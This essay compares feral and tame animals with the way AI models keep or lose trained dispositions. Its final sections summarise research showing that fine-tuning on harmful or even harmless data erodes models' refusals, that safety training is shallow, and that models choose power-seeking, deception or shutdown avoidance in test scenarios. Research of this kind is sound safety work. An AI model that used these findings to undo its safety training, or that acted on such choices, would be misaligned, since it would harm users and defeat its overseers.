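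All six feral populations that Andrade and colleagues studied had both domestic and wild ancestors. This mixed ancestry complicates the research, but it may also matter in itself. Settlers brought five domestic rabbits to Sydney in 1788, and over the next 70 years people released many more across Australia. Reports from the time mention tame rabbits with floppy ears and unusual colours. Alves and colleagues describe how most of these populations died out or did not spread.

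In 1859 a settler named Thomas Austin received 24 rabbits from England, some of them wild-caught, for hunting on his estate. Their descendants spread by about 100 km a year and within 50 years occupied an area 13 times the size of the species' native range. Alves and colleagues analysed DNA from 62 rabbits across mainland Australia and found that 57 belonged to one closely related group, which they trace to Austin's shipment. Four rabbits from Sydney were mainly of domestic descent, and their group had not spread. By then farmers had also cleared land and killed predators, which helped rabbits in general. But rabbits became pests in Tasmania and New Zealand at about the same time, after decades of harmless domestic populations, and at least New Zealand had received some of Austin's rabbits. Austin's rabbits most likely spread because their wild ancestry supplied alleles that domestic rabbits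 lacked.

Biologists can measure only the feral populations that survived, which makes domestic animals look better at recovering ancestral traits than they are. Wallace expected released animals to revert or die out, and those that died out left few skulls in museums. Gering, Incorvaia and colleagues (2019), in *Maladaptation in feral and domesticated animals*, give the bulldog as an extreme case. Its build makes it almost unable to mate without human help, so a released population would disappear before selection could change its shape.

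Feral rabbits' skulls have changed less straightforwardly than their coat colour. Sherratt, Böhmer and colleagues (2025), in *From wild to domestic and in between*, measured the skulls of 732 feral, 121 domestic and 59 wild rabbits. Relative to skull size, domestic rabbits have longer faces and smaller braincases than wild rabbits, and feral rabbits fall in between. But feral skulls change shape with size differently from both other groups, and some of the largest come from remote islands. Sherratt and colleagues conclude that feral rabbits have not simply returned to the wild form.

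A feral population with both wild and domestic ancestors could have had intermediate skulls from the start, without reverting towards the wild form. Sherratt and colleagues say it is unclear how domesticated the original immigrants were. Their feral group also includes rabbits in Europe and North Africa that may have spread partly without human help. The skulls show that feral rabbits differ from wild ones today, but not how much each population has changed since its release.

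### The same trait through different genes

A trait can return even when the genetic change that removed it remains. Wild rice drops its grains when they ripen, a trait biologists call shattering. This spreads the seed but makes harvesting difficult, so early farmers favoured plants that kept their grains. The gene *sh4* was important in this change, and domestic rice carries an allele of it that reduces shattering.

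Weedy rice, a weed of rice fields, shatters like its wild ancestor, dropping its grain when ripe. Selection for shattering is strong because the harvest removes any grain still on the stalk. Gering and colleagues report that weedy rice in the United States still has the domestic allele of *sh4*. Shattering returned through other parts of the genome, which differ between the two main groups of American weedy rice, so it probably evolved at least twice. Reversing the original mutation would require one particular change in one gene, while changes in many genes might loosen a grain.

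In Southeast Asia, wild rice grows near the fields and can cross with weedy rice. The wild allele of *sh4* has spread back into the weeds and accounts for at least part of their shattering. The comparison suggests that interbreeding affects how a trait returns more than whether it returns, provided that the trait is valuable enough and several genes can produce it.

Feral chickens on the Hawaiian island of Kauai also evolved by a new genetic route. Tropical storms in the 1980s and 1990s freed domestic chickens, which mated with a small population descended from junglefowl that Polynesians had brought centuries earlier. Johnsson, Gering and colleagues (2016), in *Feralisation targets different genomic loci to domestication in the chicken*, sequenced the genomes of 23 of the resulting birds and found 37 stretches in which individuals differed unusually little. Selection leaves such stretches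 when it spreads an allele quickly, because neighbouring DNA spreads with it.

Roughly two thirds of these stretches did not overlap with those that selection had changed in domestic chickens, though most should have if becoming feral simply reversed domestication. The Kauai population still had the versions of the genes *TSHR* and *BCDO2* that nearly all modern domestic chickens carry, alongside the wild versions. Most of the 37 stretches also resembled domestic chicken DNA more closely than junglefowl DNA. The birds seem to have adapted largely by using genetic variation that domestic chickens already had, rather than by replacing domestic DNA with wild DNA.

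Brooding is a plausible example of a trait under such selection. Hens bred for laying now rarely sit on their eggs, because a hen stops laying while she sits. Farms can hatch eggs in incubators, but in the wild an egg without a brooding hen doesn't hatch. *Genomic regions under selection in the feralization of the dingoes* reports that Kauai's feral chickens brood more than domestic ones, as junglefowl do. One of the 37 stretches contains a gene whose activity Johnsson and colleagues linked to brooding in a laboratory cross of junglefowl and laying hens.

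The genetic evidence is still tentative. Johnsson and colleagues had no DNA from before the storms, and chance can also leave a stretch of the genome with little variation. Some of the selection may have acted on the Polynesian junglefowl before they met the escaped chickens. The mixing of the two populations also produced unusual genetic variety for selection to act on, so feral chickens elsewhere may adapt more slowly.

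### When a domestic trait spreads in the wild

Some domestic traits become more common after release. Soay sheep live without management on the Scottish island of Hirta, where biologists have followed individual families for decades. Some are dark and others are light, which is the domestic colour. The dark colour has been declining, even though dark sheep are larger and large sheep tend to survive and reproduce better.

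Dark wool becomes less common because of the colour gene's position. Genes that lie close together on a chromosome usually pass to offspring together. According to Gering and colleagues, the allele for dark wool tends to be inherited with a nearby one that reduces survival or reproduction. When natural selection removes the harmful allele, it removes much of the dark wool too. A sheep that inherited the dark-wool allele without the harmful one would not have this disadvantage, but that is rare. Someone who looked only at the colours might wrongly conclude that light wool helps sheep survive.

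Selection has also kept two versions of a gene for horn size in the same sheep population. The version for large horns helps a ram win mates, while the domestic version, for smaller horns, helps it live longer. Rams with one copy of each do best overall, so neither version can easily replace the other, and time alone is unlikely to make the domestic trait disappear or take over.

Other domestic alleles may help for simpler reasons. Domestic pigs have larger litters than wild boar, and alleles from escaped pigs may have made wild boar near farms more fertile. An allele for black fur seems to have entered North American wolves through mating with dogs and then spread across the continent, perhaps because it improves survival. Gering and colleagues suspect that alleles chosen for fast growth or high fertility often help a population establish itself in the wild. In such cases, breeders and natural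 selection favour the same trait, so it can last after people stop selecting for it.

### Removing a selector in the laboratory

Experiments avoid the main problems with studying feral populations, because researchers know the ancestors, control the environment and can prevent interbreeding. In *Variation in the reversibility of evolution* (2000), Henrique Teotónio and Michael Rose used fruit flies that their laboratory had bred for many generations under different conditions. Some lines had evolved to reproduce late in life. The researchers returned the flies to the conditions of their common ancestor for 50 generations and compared them with flies that had never left those conditions.

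Some traits returned completely and others only in part, depending on the trait and on each line's earlier evolution. Teotónio and Rose also tested crosses between lines to see whether a shortage of genetic variation had limited the return. The crosses contained more variation but did not return any more completely. In a 2002 paper with Margarida Matos, they reported that one measure of the flies' overall fitness had come closer to the ancestral level than other traits had. Flies could apparently do nearly as well as their ancestors in the old environment without becoming identical to them, and once they did, little selection remained to finish the reversal.

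This supports Gering and colleagues' view of feral animals but qualifies lost variation as an explanation for incomplete reversion. Lost variation can prevent a return, as the early Australian rabbits suggest. But a population with enough variation may also revert only partly, because selection favours whatever works, and several combinations of traits may work about equally well.

Bacteria provide an even clearer case of a trait lasting after the pressure that selected for it is gone. The antibiotic streptomycin kills the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* by interfering with its protein-making machinery. Some mutations change that machinery so that the drug no longer works, but they also slow protein production. Without the drug, resistant bacteria should therefore lose out to sensitive ones, just as insecticide resistance declines in mosquitoes when spraying stops.

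In *Adaptation to the fitness costs of antibiotic resistance in Escherichia coli* (1997), Stephanie Schrag, Véronique Perrot and Bruce Levin studied two mutations that make the bacteria resistant to streptomycin. Without the drug, the mutations put the bacteria at a disadvantage of 14% and 18% per generation. At 14%, resistant cells competing with sensitive ones should fall from 99% to 1% of a population within about 70 generations. But some laboratory strains had kept their resistance for more than 10,000 generations without streptomycin.

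The explanation is compensatory mutation, a change elsewhere in the genome that reduces the harm done by an earlier mutation. The resistant bacteria had acquired mutations that restored most of their growth without removing the resistance. Reversing the original mutation would have required a change at one exact point in the DNA, but many different changes could compensate for it, so compensation was likely to come first.

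Schrag and colleagues then put the original, sensitive version of the gene back into bacteria that had compensated for resistance. Even without the drug, these bacteria did 4% to 30% worse per generation than their resistant relatives, because the compensatory mutations worked well only with the resistant version of the gene. To revert fully, a cell would have had to undo both changes, and undoing either one alone made it less competitive.

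Compensation makes the effect of time hard to predict. The longer a harmful trait lasts after its selector has gone, the more time selection has to remove it, but also the more time other mutations have to make it harmless. Stopping an antibiotic works best if sensitive bacteria can still replace the resistant ones before those adapt. In weedy rice, by contrast, changes elsewhere in the genome restored the ancestral trait and allowed the domestic allele to remain, so the survival of a domestic gene does not prove that the domestic trait survives.

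The following table compares the main cases. For the laboratory experiments, the time is the number of generations since researchers removed the selector.

| Trait | Time since release | Outcome | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size in Galápagos pigs | About 100 years | About 30% smaller than in wild boar, relative to body size | Little time, and perhaps little benefit from a larger brain |
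| Brain size in Australian pigs | About 200 years | 14% smaller than in wild boar | Scarce food may favour a small brain |
| Brain size in Mediterranean island sheep | Thousands of years | Still small | Probably little benefit from a larger brain |
| Brain size in dingoes | 3,000 to 8,600 years | Larger than in dogs of similar size | Long time in the wild, and perhaps the demands of hunting |
| Relative braincase size in Polish mink | Under 50 years | 7% to 8% below wild mink | Bodies shrank but brains hardly did |
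| Albino and black coats in rabbits | Varies; since 1859 for most Australian rabbits | Typically absent | Predators see them easily |
| Pale coats in rabbits | As above | Still present | Little effect on camouflage |
| Skull shape in rabbits | As above | Partly between wild and domestic | Mixed ancestry and new environments |
| Brooding in Kauai chickens | About 30 years | More than in domestic chickens | Eggs do not hatch without it |
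| Light wool in Soay sheep | Centuries or more | Becoming more common | The gene for dark wool lies near a harmful allele |
| Shattering in American weedy rice | Uncertain | Returned, although the domestic *sh4* allele remains | Strong selection, and several genes that can cause it |
| Life-history traits in fruit flies | 50 generations | Some returned fully, others partly | Different traits can give similar fitness |
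| Streptomycin resistance in *E. coli* | Over 10,000 generations | Still present | Compensatory mutations removed most of the disadvantage |

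## What happens to tameness when breeding for it stops

Tameness is the animal trait closest to an aligned disposition, because it is about how an animal behaves towards people. Lord, Larson and Karlsson argue in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome* that it is the one trait all domestic animals share, since biologists would hardly call an animal domesticated without it. Findings about coat colour or brain size may not apply to tameness, because whether trusting people helps an animal depends on how the people nearby treat it.

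Biologists define tameness in different ways. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* lists definitions based on less fear of people, less aggression towards them, or weaker reactions to stress in general. An animal can meet one definition but not another. For example, a street dog may run from every stranger but never bite anyone.

### Foxes bred for tameness alone

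In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, a colour variety of the red fox, at an institute in Novosibirsk. He wanted to know whether selecting only for tameness would also produce other common features of domestic animals, such as floppy ears and white patches. Lyudmila Trut, who joined the project at the start and later led it, describes how it worked in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999).

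Belyaev started with 30 males and 100 females, most of them from a commercial fur farm in Estonia. An experimenter tested each pup monthly from the age of one month until it was six or seven months old, offering it food by hand while trying to stroke it. The researchers then sorted the foxes into three classes. Class III foxes fled from people or bit when handled, Class II foxes put up with handling but showed no friendliness, and Class I foxes wagged their tails and whined at the experimenters. By the sixth generation, some pups whimpered for attention and licked people as dogs do, so the researchers added an "elite" class for them.

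In the years before 1999, the researchers typically let no more than 5% of male foxes and about 20% of females breed. They did not train the foxes and kept the animals' contact with people brief, so that any change over the generations would come from genes. The table combines Trut's 1999 figures with later ones from Trut's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*.

| Generation | Elite share of the tame foxes |
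|---|---|
| 6 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 20 | 35% |
| 30 to 35 (in 1999) | 70% to 80% |
| 58 (in 2017) | About 70% |

Tameness rose fastest early on. If the foxes' scores followed a bell curve of constant width, the average rose by about 1.1 standard deviations (a measure of how spread out the scores are) between generations 6 and 10, but by only about 0.5 in the next ten generations. Between 1999 and 2017 the share of foxes rated elite did not rise, although breeding for tameness continued. Perhaps the remaining differences between foxes came mostly from experience, which selection cannot change. The researchers also had fewer foxes to choose from after the Russian economic crisis forced them to cut the herd from 700 to 100.

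To check whether the tameness was genetic, Trut moved embryos between tame mothers and mothers from a line bred for aggression. The pups' coat colours identified the transplants. In one litter, an aggressive mother's own pups growled at people, while her tame foster pups rushed to the cage door to greet them. She grabbed the foster pups by the neck and threw them back into the nest. Pups repeatedly behaved like their genetic mothers rather than the mothers that raised them.

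Trut estimates that genes account for only about 35% of the variation in how defensively ordinary farm foxes react to people. Selection also seems to have worked partly by giving pups more time to get used to people. Ordinary pups begin to show fear of unfamiliar things at six weeks, but pups of the tame line do so only at nine weeks or later.

### Founders that were already friendly

*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traces the founders of Belyaev's fox experiment to Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where fur farmers had bred foxes in captivity since the 1880s. Popular accounts often say instead that Belyaev turned wild foxes into something like dogs within ten generations. In 1928 Leo Frank, a promoter of the fur trade, supplied 65 pairs to start a Russian fur industry. A 1922 photograph shows him holding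 one of his farm's foxes in his arms. DNA inherited only from the mother pointed to Canadian ancestors in all 24 of the experiment's foxes sampled.

Belyaev accurately described the founders as farm foxes, and Trut wrote that they were tamer than wild ones. Their longer history helps explain why the experiment worked so quickly. Belyaev did not have to wait for new mutations because he could select for friendliness genes that the farm population already carried. Lord and colleagues note that dog breeders have changed a behaviour in as few as three generations when they started with dogs that already showed it. When Belyaev tried the same with wild river otters, few of them bred in captivity and he gave up.

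The history also weakens the claim that selection for tameness produced the floppy ears and white patches. Both already occurred on Prince Edward Island, where farmers bred for white markings. White patches were more common in the tame line, at 12% compared with 1% in unselected foxes, but nobody has shown that the tamer foxes within the line are the ones with patches. In such a small population, chance could have made the patches common. Wright and colleagues (2020), in *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, accept some of these points about the foxes' origins but consider the criteria for a domestication trait too restrictive.

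Neither side disputes that the tame foxes' friendliness is heritable. If it increased because existing genes for it became more common, the genes for fear may have become rarer without disappearing. The population could then quickly become fearful again if fearful foxes had more offspring than tame ones. The aggressive line shows that farm foxes respond readily to selection in that direction.

### The experiment nobody seems to have done

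No one appears to have published a measurement of tameness after selection for it stopped, either in the Novosibirsk foxes or in any other animal bred for it. Breeders in Novosibirsk never stopped selecting for tameness. *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL*, a 2015 study of the foxes' genes, describes the selection as continuing in a closed line of about 300 breeding animals. The best-known experiment on tameness therefore provides evidence of how fast selection can build up a disposition, but almost none of how long the disposition would last after selection stopped.

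Theory gives a partial answer. Animal breeders predict the effect of selection with the formula

*R* = *h*² × *S*

where *S* is how far the chosen parents exceed the average of their generation, *h*² is the heritability (the share of the variation that parents pass on) and *R* is how far their offspring exceed that average. If *h*² is 0.35 and the parents score 10 points above average, the offspring will score about 3.5 points above it. If every fox is equally likely to breed, *S* is zero and so is *R*. The average then stays roughly where it is, apart from chance and new mutations. For tameness to decline steadily, less tame foxes have to leave more offspring.

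Caged foxes probably would not lose their tameness if breeding for it stopped. Stress makes it harder for animals to breed in captivity, and fearful foxes are under more stress. Trut reports that vixens of the tame line mature about a month earlier than others and have one more pup per litter, though Lord and colleagues found no increase in fertility. Commercial fur farms also usually get rid of very aggressive animals. A tame line that bred freely on a farm could easily stay tame for decades.

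Living in a forest would be a much harder test. Several tame foxes escaped for days at a time, and all came back. Trut thinks they would probably have died if they had stayed away. If a whole population escaped and starved, nobody would learn from it how fast tameness declines.

The experiment would be simple to design and could be modelled on *What are the costs of learning?*, the study of wasps bred for quick learning. The researchers relaxed selection after ten generations and compared the wasps with lines they had never selected. This comparison matters because behaviour can shift for other reasons. In *Combined change of behavioral traits for domestication and gene-networks in mice*, even mice not selected for tameness changed on the tameness tests over the generations. Foxes breed once a year, so following them for as long as the wasps, 30 generations after continuous selection ended,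 would take about 30 years, while mice would take much less time.

### What kittens inherit and what they learn

Tomcats take little part in raising kittens, which makes it possible to separate a father's genetic influence from upbringing. Turner, Feaver and colleagues found in *Variation in domestic cat behaviour towards humans* (1986) that kittens of some fathers were reliably friendlier to people than kittens of others, a difference that was probably genetic. Mothers could have affected their kittens through both genes and behaviour, and Turner and colleagues recommended further studies to separate the two.

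Sandra McCune followed this up in a study, published in 1995, that compared kittens of a friendly father with kittens of an unfriendly one. Within each group, people regularly handled some kittens from the age of two weeks and left others largely alone. When tested at about a year old, cats with a friendly father approached a person sooner and stayed closer, and so did cats that people had handled as kittens.

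McCune also gave the cats an unfamiliar object to investigate. Cats with a friendly father approached it sooner, and handling made no difference. McCune concluded that these cats had inherited boldness towards anything new, rather than a liking for people in particular. A bold kitten presumably has more chances to learn that people are harmless, but it still needs contact with them to do so.

A kitten also has to meet people early. *Conspecific and Human Sociality in the Domestic Cat* describes experiments in which people handled kittens for 15 or 40 minutes a day over different age ranges, such as weeks one to five or weeks four to eight. Handling worked best between the second and seventh weeks, and more handling made kittens friendlier. According to *The Mechanics of Social Interactions Between Cats and Their Owners*, cats handled often during this period remain trusting, and researchers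 have confirmed this up to at least age three.

A litter can therefore become wary of people in a single generation without any genetic change. If a friendly pet cat gives birth behind a shed and nobody finds the kittens until they are ten weeks old, they will probably hiss and hide, although their genes are the same as if they had been born in the kitchen. If one of them later had kittens and people handled those kittens early enough, most of them could grow up friendly. Someone who saw only the wary adults might wrongly conclude that the family had reverted to the wild type.

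So the main thing kittens reliably inherit is an ability to become tame. Similarly, a developer can pass on a training recipe, but each newly pretrained model still has to be trained. The foxes' longer learning period suggests that breeding can strengthen the ability to become tame, but early experience with people is still necessary, and the tame fox pups did meet people from the age of one month, when their tests began.

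### Feral birds, fish and dogs

Gering and colleagues report that feral roosters, quail and guppies are more fearful, aggressive and alert to predators than domestic ones. But most of the measurements don't test how the animals respond to people. The roosters are more aggressive towards other chickens, and the guppies are better at avoiding predators. Feral chickens are also warier of unfamiliar things, which is closer to a loss of tameness, since a person may be unfamiliar too. Gering and colleagues add that nobody has systematically worked out how much of such changes is learned and how much is genetic.

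Selection can change fear of people without much affecting other behaviour. *Effects of Divergent Selection for Fear of Humans on Behaviour* describes red junglefowl that researchers bred for either high or low fear of people. The two lines differed clearly in fear, but only slightly in how they foraged, explored or behaved towards other birds. A feral rooster could therefore fight its rivals more than its farmyard ancestors did and be no more afraid of people than they were.

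Breeding typically changes how easily a behaviour is triggered but leaves the behaviour itself intact, according to *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, a scientific review of fur farming. Domestic pigs, for example, are less vigilant than wild boar but still want to build nests before giving birth. If breeding has only raised an animal's threshold for alarm, a few bad experiences could make it look wild again without any genetic change.

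Free-ranging dogs have kept much of their tameness. In 2017 Debottam Bhattacharjee and colleagues offered 103 street dogs in India a choice between food on the ground and food in a stranger's hand. The dogs avoided touching the stranger, and they had reason to be cautious, because people on Indian streets often chase or hurt dogs. After repeated meetings they became more trusting, and petting increased their trust more than food did. They could still form a bond with a person, even though people do not control most of their breeding.

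Dingoes have lived apart from people for much longer, and most avoid people. Yet in 2017 Angie Johnston and colleagues reported that dingoes in a sanctuary made eye contact with people more than wolves do, though less than dogs do. Dingoes may have lost some of their friendliness during thousands of years in the wild, or they may never have had as much as dogs do now, because their ancestors reached Australia long before people created most modern breeds. Nobody can tell which is right without the original dogs for comparison.

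### Selection without a breeder

The street dogs are also a poor test of what happens when nothing selects for tameness, because living near people still rewards it. A dog that panics whenever someone walks past misses much of the food people throw away, and one that bites children is likely to be killed. Dogs between these extremes do best, and their pups inherit some of their temperament. Göttert and Perry (2023) argue in *Going Wild in the City* that almost any animal that thrives in a city is probably the product of unintended selection for tolerating people. Even wild foxes show this tolerance, and Lord and colleagues mention some that used cat doors to reach dens under houses.

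People can also select against tameness. Hunters find it easier to shoot a feral pig that lets them come close, so hunting favours pigs that run away. Where there are no people, a pig's attitude to them doesn't affect its survival, and tameness should decay slowly unless it comes with a general lack of caution that also makes the pig easier prey. "Feral" therefore covers populations in which selection favours tameness, opposes it or does not act on it, and averaging across them would reveal little.

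In *Cat Sense* (2013), the biologist John Bradshaw worries about the widespread neutering of pet cats. Owners and rescue workers tend to take in the friendliest strays and have them neutered, so the cats that keep breeding are increasingly those that avoid people. If friendliness is partly genetic, kittens could slowly become harder to tame, even though nearly everyone involved wants friendly cats. This is a prediction, and early handling could hide such a trend for a long time.

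Tolerance of people does not guarantee good behaviour towards them. On the Australian island of K'gari, dingoes that had learned to expect food from visitors lost much of their fear, and in 2001 dingoes there killed a nine-year-old boy. Selection by access to food can favour boldness without gentleness. Belyaev's team avoided this problem by excluding aggressive foxes from breeding and later selecting for friendliness.

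### Do pigs revert while dogs stay dogs?

According to a popular claim, domestication is shallow in pigs and deep in dogs. In *Feralisation*, the blogger xianyangcb writes that a pig in the wild starts growing hairier and more aggressive within its own lifetime and that its descendants regain all their wild traits within a few generations, whereas dogs never become wolves. The blogger then asks whether AI systems that keep learning after release would lose their trained harmlessness.

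The first part of the claim is plausible for some traits, but it concerns individual pigs. A pig that lives outdoors in winter can grow a thicker coat, and a boar's tusks keep growing throughout its life. Most farm pigs die at about six months, so people rarely see an old one. Breeding seasons are flexible too. Lord and colleagues point out that wild boar breed all year round when they have enough food, and that domestic pigs are less fertile outside the ancestral season. A pig can become more like a boar in these respects because domestication never removed its capacity to do so.

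Later generations of feral animals don't regain all wild traits. Feral pigs in several places still have small brains after a century or more, and Gering and colleagues report that coat colours from domestic pigs are common among feral pigs on Pacific islands. Feral pigs that look very much like boar have often interbred with them.

Feral dogs do not turn into wolves, but feral pigs do not turn into their exact ancestors either. Göttert and Perry write that a "rewilded" dog is "a new entity, not wolf 2.0", because domestication has already changed what natural selection can act on. Modern wolves are also the wrong standard because, as Lord and colleagues note, the wolves from which dogs descend are extinct. A feral dog could in principle regain an ancestral trait and still not resemble any living wolf.

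The two species differ largely because the comparison is between a change in individual pigs and a change in a whole lineage of dogs. Individual dogs can also become wild in a single generation. In 1961 Daniel Freedman, John King and Orville Elliot reported on puppies raised in a large fenced field with almost no human contact. Those that first met people in their early weeks soon accepted them. Those that first met people at 14 weeks avoided them so strongly that the researchers could no longer establish a normal relationship with them, even though the puppies were cocker spaniels and beagles, breeds that people had selected for friendliness over many generations.

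## Whether later training removes aligned dispositions

AI researchers can test whether a trained disposition lasts by training the model further on something else and measuring how much of the disposition is left. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment on tame foxes, which would mean breeding them without selecting for tameness and measuring the result. AI researchers can also keep an exact copy of the original model, while biologists who study feral animals almost never have an exact copy of the ancestor.

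Later training can weaken a disposition through forgetting or counter-training, which correspond to relaxed and reversed selection. In forgetting, the new training doesn't reward the disposition, which fades as the weights change for other reasons. For example, a customer-service model might refuse fewer harmful requests after a company fine-tunes it on recipes. In counter-training, the new training rewards the opposite disposition, as when a company rewards the model for answering everything, or for winning customers or votes by any means that work. A developer can probably prevent forgetting by mixing some old safety examples into the new data, but under counter-training those examples have to outweigh the reward for the opposite behavior.

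### Do models spring back?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) report the result closest to reversion. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, they argue that fine-tuned models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining, which they call elasticity. It consists of resistance, a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original patterns, and rebound, the tendency of a more thoroughly aligned model to return to its pretrained behaviour faster when fine-tuned in the opposite direction.

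They treat a language model as a way of compressing text. If a model assigns a word probability *p*, an efficient code can represent that word in −log₂ *p* bits. For example, a word with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and a word with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Better predictions make the code shorter, so training a model to predict text also trains it to compress text.

A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly. If it has to fit an enormous body of pretraining text and a small set of alignment examples, it gets the shortest total code by fitting the pretraining text well. Ji and colleagues compare this to a region that gives resources to its metropolis before its villages. They then derive what happens when someone adds a little new data of a different kind. Let *N* be the size of a dataset and Δ the amount by which the model's fit to it worsens. Up to a constant factor,

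*N*(pretraining) × Δ(pretraining) ≈ *N*(alignment) × Δ(alignment)

If a model was trained on a thousand times as much pretraining text as alignment data, later training worsens its fit to the alignment data roughly a thousand times as fast as its fit to the pretraining text. Similarly, when two springs joined end to end are pulled, the weak one stretches much more than the stiff one.

The derivation assumes that the model learns from all the data together and that the text follows a particular statistical distribution. Developers train models in stages, and the data a model learns from last may affect it more than that data's share of the total would suggest.

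To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models on each of three datasets and saved a version after each third of the data. They then trained later versions on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier versions on the answers of later ones. Training later versions on earlier answers produced a lower training loss, a measure of prediction error, in all 27 comparisons. Some differences were substantial, such as 0.159 against 0.202, but the smallest was 0.1719 against 0.1721. The earlier versions' answers may simply have been more predictable text, which would produce the same pattern even if the models had no tendency to return to their earlier behaviour. The earliest version had already gone through a third of the fine-tuning, so the test did not return any model to its pretrained state.

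To test for rebound, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe answers started out safer, but they lost their safety faster and ended up less safe than the others. The decline then levelled off. Models trained to write positive and then negative film reviews showed the same pattern. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. The size comparison covered only models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, which is too narrow a range to predict whether the trend continues up to today's leading systems. If it does, more safety training of the same kind could make them more fragile.

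The rebound experiment also used counter-training, because the unsafe answers taught the opposite of the safe ones. It shows that a small amount of training can undo a larger amount, but not that a model drifts back without counter-training. A model does not drift at all if its weights stay the same.

The pretrained model differs from a wild ancestor in other ways too. It lacks a wolf's fairly settled ways of responding to people, and it was shaped by text that people chose rather than by survival in the wild. Also, a model that fully reverted would stop behaving like an assistant, while a model that has lost only its refusals can still answer questions helpfully.

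Training a safety-trained model on harmful answers can make it more likely to give them than the pretrained model it came from. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that a pretrained Llama 2 model gave harmful answers to about 69% of harmful requests, while the chat version gave almost none. After deliberate training on harmful answers, the chat version gave them 88% of the time.

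### When harmless training weakens refusals

Ordinary customers adapt models without trying to sabotage them, so Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, also fine-tuned Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on widely used collections of harmless instructions and answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests, covering 11 kinds of use that the developers prohibited, and had GPT-4 score the answers. Both models became less safe, though less so than after training on harmful examples.

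Qi and colleagues offered two possible explanations. The models might have forgotten their safety training, or the new data might have shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. The second would be a mild form of counter-training, because training on data in which every request gets a helpful answer reinforces answering, even if none of the requests is harmful.

Experiments on newer models give some support to the second explanation. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied three Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion weights. Training on ordinary harmless data did fairly little damage to their refusals of harmful requests. Training a model to answer harmless requests that it would otherwise have refused did much more damage, provided the model generalized from those examples. If it could fit them using a superficial feature, its refusals of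 harmful requests mostly survived.

Training a model to stop refusing harmless requests that merely look harmful is good for customers, and a safety team would want it too. But if done carelessly, this training could also teach the model to refuse less in general, and checking the training data for harmful content would not reveal the problem.

Later training may erode safety behaviour through several mechanisms at once. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists evidence that safety behaviour depends on a small part of the network's weights, and that the effect of new data depends partly on how similar they are to the data used for alignment. Ordinary fine-tuning can therefore be nearly harmless for one combination of model and dataset and damaging for another, so a developer has to test each one.

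Later training may weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests while leaving its ability to recognise them. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a simple calculation on a network's internal activity can still separate harmful requests from harmless ones after refusals have declined. Breeding likewise often makes an animal's behaviour harder to trigger without eliminating it. If a model can still recognise harmful requests, restoring its refusals may take less work than instilling them did.

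### How deep safety training goes

A disposition is easier to remove if it depends on a small change in behaviour. Qi and colleagues (2024) found that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer. Llama 2's chat version began 96% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers began the pretrained model's answers with a refusal of this kind, its rate of harmful answers fell from 69% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the wording. The pretrained model could already continue a refusal sensibly, so safety training only had to make it start one.

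The researchers also compared how the chat and pretrained versions predicted each word of a harmful answer. The two differed greatly over the first few words and much less after that. Ordinary training gives a model little reason to change its predictions for the later words. People don't normally write example answers that start to help with a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always refuses at once never reaches the later part of a harmful answer, so the scorer can't penalise it there. Fine-tuning on harmful examples likewise changed the first few words most, which helps explain why so little of it was enough.

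Developers can train models to stay safe beyond the first few words of an answer. Qi and colleagues added training examples in which an answer begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal, which made the models' safety more robust. They also designed a form of fine-tuning that limits how much the first few words of an answer can change, so that refusals last better when someone trains the model on harmful data.

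*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) goes further by presenting safety training in stages. It measures how strongly the training suppresses each successive word of 200 unsafe answers. Across three models, total suppression was about three times as large as with a standard method. Between the 20th and 100th positions, where shallow training has usually lost its effect, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0. Deeper training also has a signal inside models to build on. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), a model's internal activity distinguishes harmful content more clearly as a harmful answer goes on, even though the model keeps writing it.

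Shallow refusals therefore result partly from how developers have trained models, and are not a fixed property of neural networks. But the staged method was tested on whether refusals hold throughout one answer, and refusals that do will not necessarily hold through ten later rounds of training.

### Dispositions set during pretraining

If pretraining affects a model so strongly, developers could use it to instil the dispositions they want. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by pretraining models with 6.9 billion weights. Each model learned from 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of general text, then 50 billion tokens of higher-quality material. One model received ordinary text, and another received text from which the researchers had filtered most discussion of AI. For two more, they added invented articles, stories and papers about AI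 systems in difficult situations, which made up about 1% of the text. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, one of which would help an AI system gain power, deceive people or avoid being shut down. They had based the invented documents on 2,671 of these scenarios and held back the other 1,503 to see whether the effect carried over to scenarios the documents hadn't used.

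| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices in scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices in held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones. The filtered model's training data contained very little about AI systems facing such choices, while many of the added documents described a system that considered the harmful action and rejected it.

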